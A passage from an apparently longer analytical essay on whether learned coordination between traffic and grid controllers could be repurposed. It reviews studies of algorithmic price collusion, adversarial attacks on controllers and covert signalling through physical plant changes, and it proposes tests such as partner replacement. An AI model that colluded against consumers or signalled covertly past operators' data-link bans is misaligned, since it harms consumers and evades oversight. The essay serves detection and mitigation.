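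Published tests of altered conditions measure overall performance but not the coupling between controllers. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) simulated detectors that failed in bursts, about 16% of the time overall. Controllers trained without failures became very unreliable, even after small changes in their inputs. A change in the physical system being controlled could alter readings just as much, even if every detector worked.

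The microgrid study tested a milder change, in which solar output was 15% lower than forecast and demand was 15% higher. The lowest daily cost rose by 6%, but average unserved demand rose by 61%. The study also applied its method to a network with several routes between nodes, where the highest daily cost was about 5.7 times that of the original network. The two networks differ in more than their layout, so this comparison doesn't show how controllers trained on one would perform on the other.

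## Whether learned coupling could serve another purpose

Controllers that learned to coordinate to keep queues short or voltage steady might later coordinate for another purpose. This could happen in three ways. Suppose West has learned to release a small group of cars before a stadium crowd, and East has learned to clear its approach in response.

- Changed reward: the two lights keep learning under a new reward, such as one that counts only the traffic on a toll road, and their coordination starts to work against the operator's original aim.
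- Manipulation: a faulty or hostile controller at West releases the small group when there is no crowd, and East clears its approach for nothing.
- New content: a more capable system takes over West and deliberately uses such groups to convey something they never stood for in training, such as a maintenance schedule.

### Learned price collusion

The closest evidence on a changed reward comes from studies of simulated markets, in which algorithms learn to coordinate on high prices without exchanging messages or being told to coordinate. The algorithms are rewarded for profit from the start, so the studies don't show what happens when controllers trained for a public purpose get a new reward.

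Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. In each round, both algorithms observed the previous round's prices and picked one of 15 new ones. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

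Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit, π_N is the profit when each firm competes as if there were only one round, and π_M is the profit when the firms jointly charge the monopoly price. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings.

When one algorithm cut its price, its rival punished it with lower prices for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high level. This suggests that the high prices didn't come from a failure to learn that undercutting pays. Algorithms that gave much less weight to future profits had a gain of only 16%, and up to about 12% could come just from rounding the competitive price to one of the 15 available.

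Researchers disagree about how well this collusion survives outside training. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. This was in effect a partner replacement test, and the result shows strong learned coupling. But the algorithms kept learning, and in less than a tenth of the original learning time they settled on a level of collusion somewhat lower than with their first partners.

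In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran a similar test with learning switched off. When the algorithms faced new partners, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the profit gain fell by 72% on average, and most of what remained went to the firm with lower costs. Collusion largely returned when the algorithms resumed learning, but this took too many rounds to be practical in most markets.

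Learning time is a serious limit on these results. At one mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about eight years at one round every five minutes. Newer algorithms may need less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning, though only in some runs.

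Whether pricing algorithms collude also depends on how they explore and which competitors they face. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning doesn't collude if it keeps trying enough random actions. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) models a game in which two firms each choose a pretrained policy and its learning rule. When the firms had equal costs, every type of algorithm tested had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Unequal costs greatly reduced collusion, as did shorter interactions for Q-learning. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most of the evidence concerns two firms, and that theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more firms. Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion with three or four.

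For traffic and grid controllers, the results suggest that a changed reward is most dangerous if the same partners keep learning together for a long time. A direct test would train pairs for low total delay, change the reward, and compare them with new pairs that start under the changed reward. If the experienced pairs learned the unwanted coordination faster, that would indicate that their earlier coupling had helped.

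### Collusion in electricity markets

Calvano and colleagues' algorithms could observe each other's exact prices, but bidders in an electricity market usually know less. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) simulated four generators on a seven-node network. Each generator observed its own output and profit and the market price at every node, and chose how steeply its asking price rose with output. The generators trained together, using critics with access to joint market information, and then bid without exchanging messages.

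The researchers trained generators in 18 versions of this market, half of them with limits on how much power each line could carry. Prices rose much further above the competitive level with these limits. A generator can charge more when a full line keeps out its rivals' power, and this requires no coordination. To separate such market power from collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran three tests on three of the cases:

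1. They forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit. Under collusion, the others should lower their bids for a while, reduce its profit and then return to their old bids.
2. They retrained the generators with very little memory and little weight on future profits. Under collusion, this should lower the bids and end the punishment.
3. They let the generators take turns switching to the bid with the highest immediate profit. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain initially but end up worse off.

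Two cases, both with low demand, gave results broadly consistent with collusion. The third had medium demand and passed none of the tests, so the researchers attribute its high prices to market power. They had selected the three cases as the most informative, so the two-out-of-three result can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be.

Even the two positive cases are ambiguous. Retraining with little memory ended the response to a deviation but did not consistently lower the bids, which suggests that market power accounted for part of the high prices. The loss of the response is also weak evidence that it was punishment, because a generator with almost no record of past prices and sales can't make ordinary competitive responses either, such as lowering its bid after losing sales. Competing companies would also be unlikely to share the joint information that the critics used in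 training.

If the response was punishment, the generators were reading the state, because they had to use market prices and their own results to detect the deviation. The tests don't show that any generator chose its bids to inform the others. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly suggests that pricing algorithms may simply interpret signs in the market and pursue a long-term goal, without a truly collusive strategy.

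Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated battery operators that learned independently from past prices and their own payoffs. The operators quickly reached what looked like collusion, but Abada and Lambin argue that too little exploration could be the cause. An algorithm that stops experimenting too early may miss a more competitive action with a higher payoff.

There is also field evidence of coordination between batteries, though not of learned signaling. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's main electricity market, where many owners buy bidding software from the same providers. He estimated how much weight each battery's bids gave to the profits of rival owners' batteries on the same software, where 0 means no weight and 1 means as much weight as its own profit.

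The weight was close to 1 in the evening peak when one provider's software ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Below 30%, this effect did not appear. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year. As a check, he replaced each group of batteries that shared software with similar batteries on other software. None of the 500 replacements explained the bids as well.

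Shared software could produce the same pattern through common rules or joint calculations, even if these batteries' controllers had not learned to respond to one another's signals. The study shows that coordination against consumers' interests can occur on a working grid, but the link it identifies between the batteries is their software provider.

### Faulty and hostile participants

A participant can manipulate another controller without access to its software by changing what that controller observes. Eschenbaum and colleagues cite work by Gleave and colleagues showing that opponents can exploit policies trained through self-play, especially in environments with many variables. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that specially trained opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by inducing serious blunders rather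 than by playing well.

These results come from contests in which one side gains when the other loses. Neighboring traffic-signal controllers normally have compatible objectives, so they get little training against an adversarial neighbor.

Research on traffic signals has mostly examined false reports from vehicles. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) considers a small group of vehicles that have no access to the controllers' policies and learn to send false information to shorten their own trips. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) argues that many earlier studies assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. It examines a single roadside attacker who can observe one lane and has no access to the controller.

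False reports are messages, so the damage they cause isn't evidence that a controller is vulnerable to real changes in traffic. Banning messages between controllers wouldn't stop them, but banning all incoming data would. Vanneste and colleagues' test with false messages showed that the damage can be considerable when controllers depend on incoming data.

A ban on messaging would not stop a participant from signaling through changes to the shared system. In Eschenbaum's Australian data, the most profitable change in a single battery's bids would have moved the regional price by a median of $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and by more than $6 in the top tenth of cases. Every other bidder in the region would have seen the price change. In the earlier three-node example, one inverter moved its neighbor's voltage by 2%, two-fifths of the usual 5% tolerance.

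Much of this influence would work through ordinary feedback. If a fault keeps one battery charging and pulls the voltage down, neighboring batteries may discharge to correct it and have nothing left for the evening peak. Learned coupling would add to the risk if a small, easily made change in the physical system set off a much larger response than it would under a fixed control rule.

### New content

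None of the traffic or grid studies described here shows a controller using a learned convention to convey something new, and none tested for it. Power talk and Wu and colleagues' Act2Comm both carry arbitrary data, but only between senders and receivers that people had paired. In Act2Comm, the receiver also needed to know which states belonged to each message.

An existing convention would be of limited use to a more capable system. If East's policy no longer changes, East can respond to a small early group of cars only in the ways it learned, such as clearing its approach. A new system at West could manipulate East by triggering that response at the wrong time, but it could not communicate a maintenance schedule to East.

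If a capable system also ran East, the two systems could exchange new content, but they would still have to agree on a code. Two copies of the same system might choose the same code without contact, much as separately trained other-play agents all chose the lever with a reward of 0.9. No experiment described here tests this on a road or a grid. Such systems would have little need for the old convention, because they could signal through any variation in the plant that both could recognize.

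### The case for concern and the case against it

The case for concern starts with capabilities that researchers have demonstrated separately. Algorithms have learned to coordinate against consumers without being instructed to. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the new pairs relearned to coordinate much faster than the algorithms had first learned it. Neural networks can send messages through their control actions with a modest loss of reward. Turkcan's traffic simulation already used language models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Luo and colleagues' pricing games, language models that had colluded more before the test tended to keep colluding, or to resume it, after a rival exploited them.

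A slow channel could also carry a useful amount of information over time, and blocking data links would not close it. At the earlier rate of about 4 bits an hour, a controller could send roughly 35,000 bits in a year, or about two pages of plain text.

The first argument against learned coupling serving another purpose is how the controllers were trained. The networks in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's study had two hidden layers of 256 units each, with about 66,000 connections between the layers. A network of that size can encode complicated responses to prices, but its training did not reward representing anything outside the market.

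The rate of 4 bits an hour assumes perfect observations and a shared formula. On a real feeder, load changes would mask much of the signal. Extra variation in the controllers' actions also worsens performance, so further training for ordinary control would tend to remove it unless the resulting response made up for the loss. A receiver also couldn't interpret a new message without a code for it.

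These objections are strong against the idea that today's small controllers could signal new content, and weaker where both controllers are capable systems. They do less to rule out harm from a changed reward, because coordination increases the reward of profit-seeking agents, and they don't need a code for new content to coordinate. Manipulation requires even less, since one participant can exploit a response that already exists.

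### Measures that would weaken or reveal coupling

If each controller were trained with several separately trained partners, codes that work with only one partner would be less useful. The best evidence that controllers can do without such codes comes from the card game Hanabi, where agents trained with basic off-belief learning scored only about 13% lower than agents that used conventions. The loss would probably be smaller on roads and grids, where much useful behavior works with any partner, but the studies described here didn't measure it.

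Training with varied partners would not necessarily remove coordination, because it could still favor a convention that works with all of them. Limiting what controllers observe might not remove it either. Eschenbaum and colleagues let each pricing algorithm observe only its own last price, and in some markets prices still settled at a high level and stayed almost the same with a new partner. The researchers call this robust collusion. But an algorithm that can't observe its rival can't punish it, so by Calvano and colleagues' standard the high prices could reflect poor learning rather than collusion, though consumers would pay more in either case.

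Retraining controllers separately would break conventions that depend on a particular partner, but the loss in performance is hard to predict. In Hanabi, pairing separately trained agents lowered scores by between about an eighth and nine-tenths, and Liu and colleagues' batteries also worked badly together. The operator would also have to stop the controllers from learning after retraining, or they could develop a new convention, as Calvano and colleagues' rematched pairs did.

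Giving each controller its own learning algorithm is not enough to prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms colluded even though each had its own table of learned values. But Abada and Lambin report that a regulator could improve the outcome in their battery market by enforcing decentralized learning or intervening during learning.

In power networks, control loops that restore voltage or frequency to its normal level would weaken signals that depend on a lasting change in either, which is why converters have to disable these loops for power talk. Keeping a loop on where one already runs takes little extra effort, but faster signals would still get through, and a ban on messaging might stop loops that need a data link.

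Roads have no direct equivalent, but an operator could return the traffic lights to a fixed plan or keep their green times close to one. Either would leave less room for implicit signaling but lose some of the benefit of learned control. In Kwesiga and colleagues' simulation, returning fully to the street's existing plan would have lost travel-time savings of up to 24%.

Routine partner replacement tests in a simulator would reveal coupling without affecting live performance. The two pricing studies show how large a dependence such tests can expose. The replacement should come from a different developer or training method, because if all the controllers share the same convention, swapping one for another will show no loss. For example, replacing one Australian battery's software with another copy from the same provider would leave the link between the batteries in place.

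Operators could also look for that kind of link by forcing one controller to deviate in the simulator and recording how the others respond, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did. If they have detailed records from a working market, they could compare groups on the same software with matched groups on different software, as Eschenbaum did. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a simpler test for collusion based on price patterns. Any of these tests could flag controllers that respond alike because of a common rule, so an operator who finds a strong link would still need the retraining test to tell whether it involves signaling.
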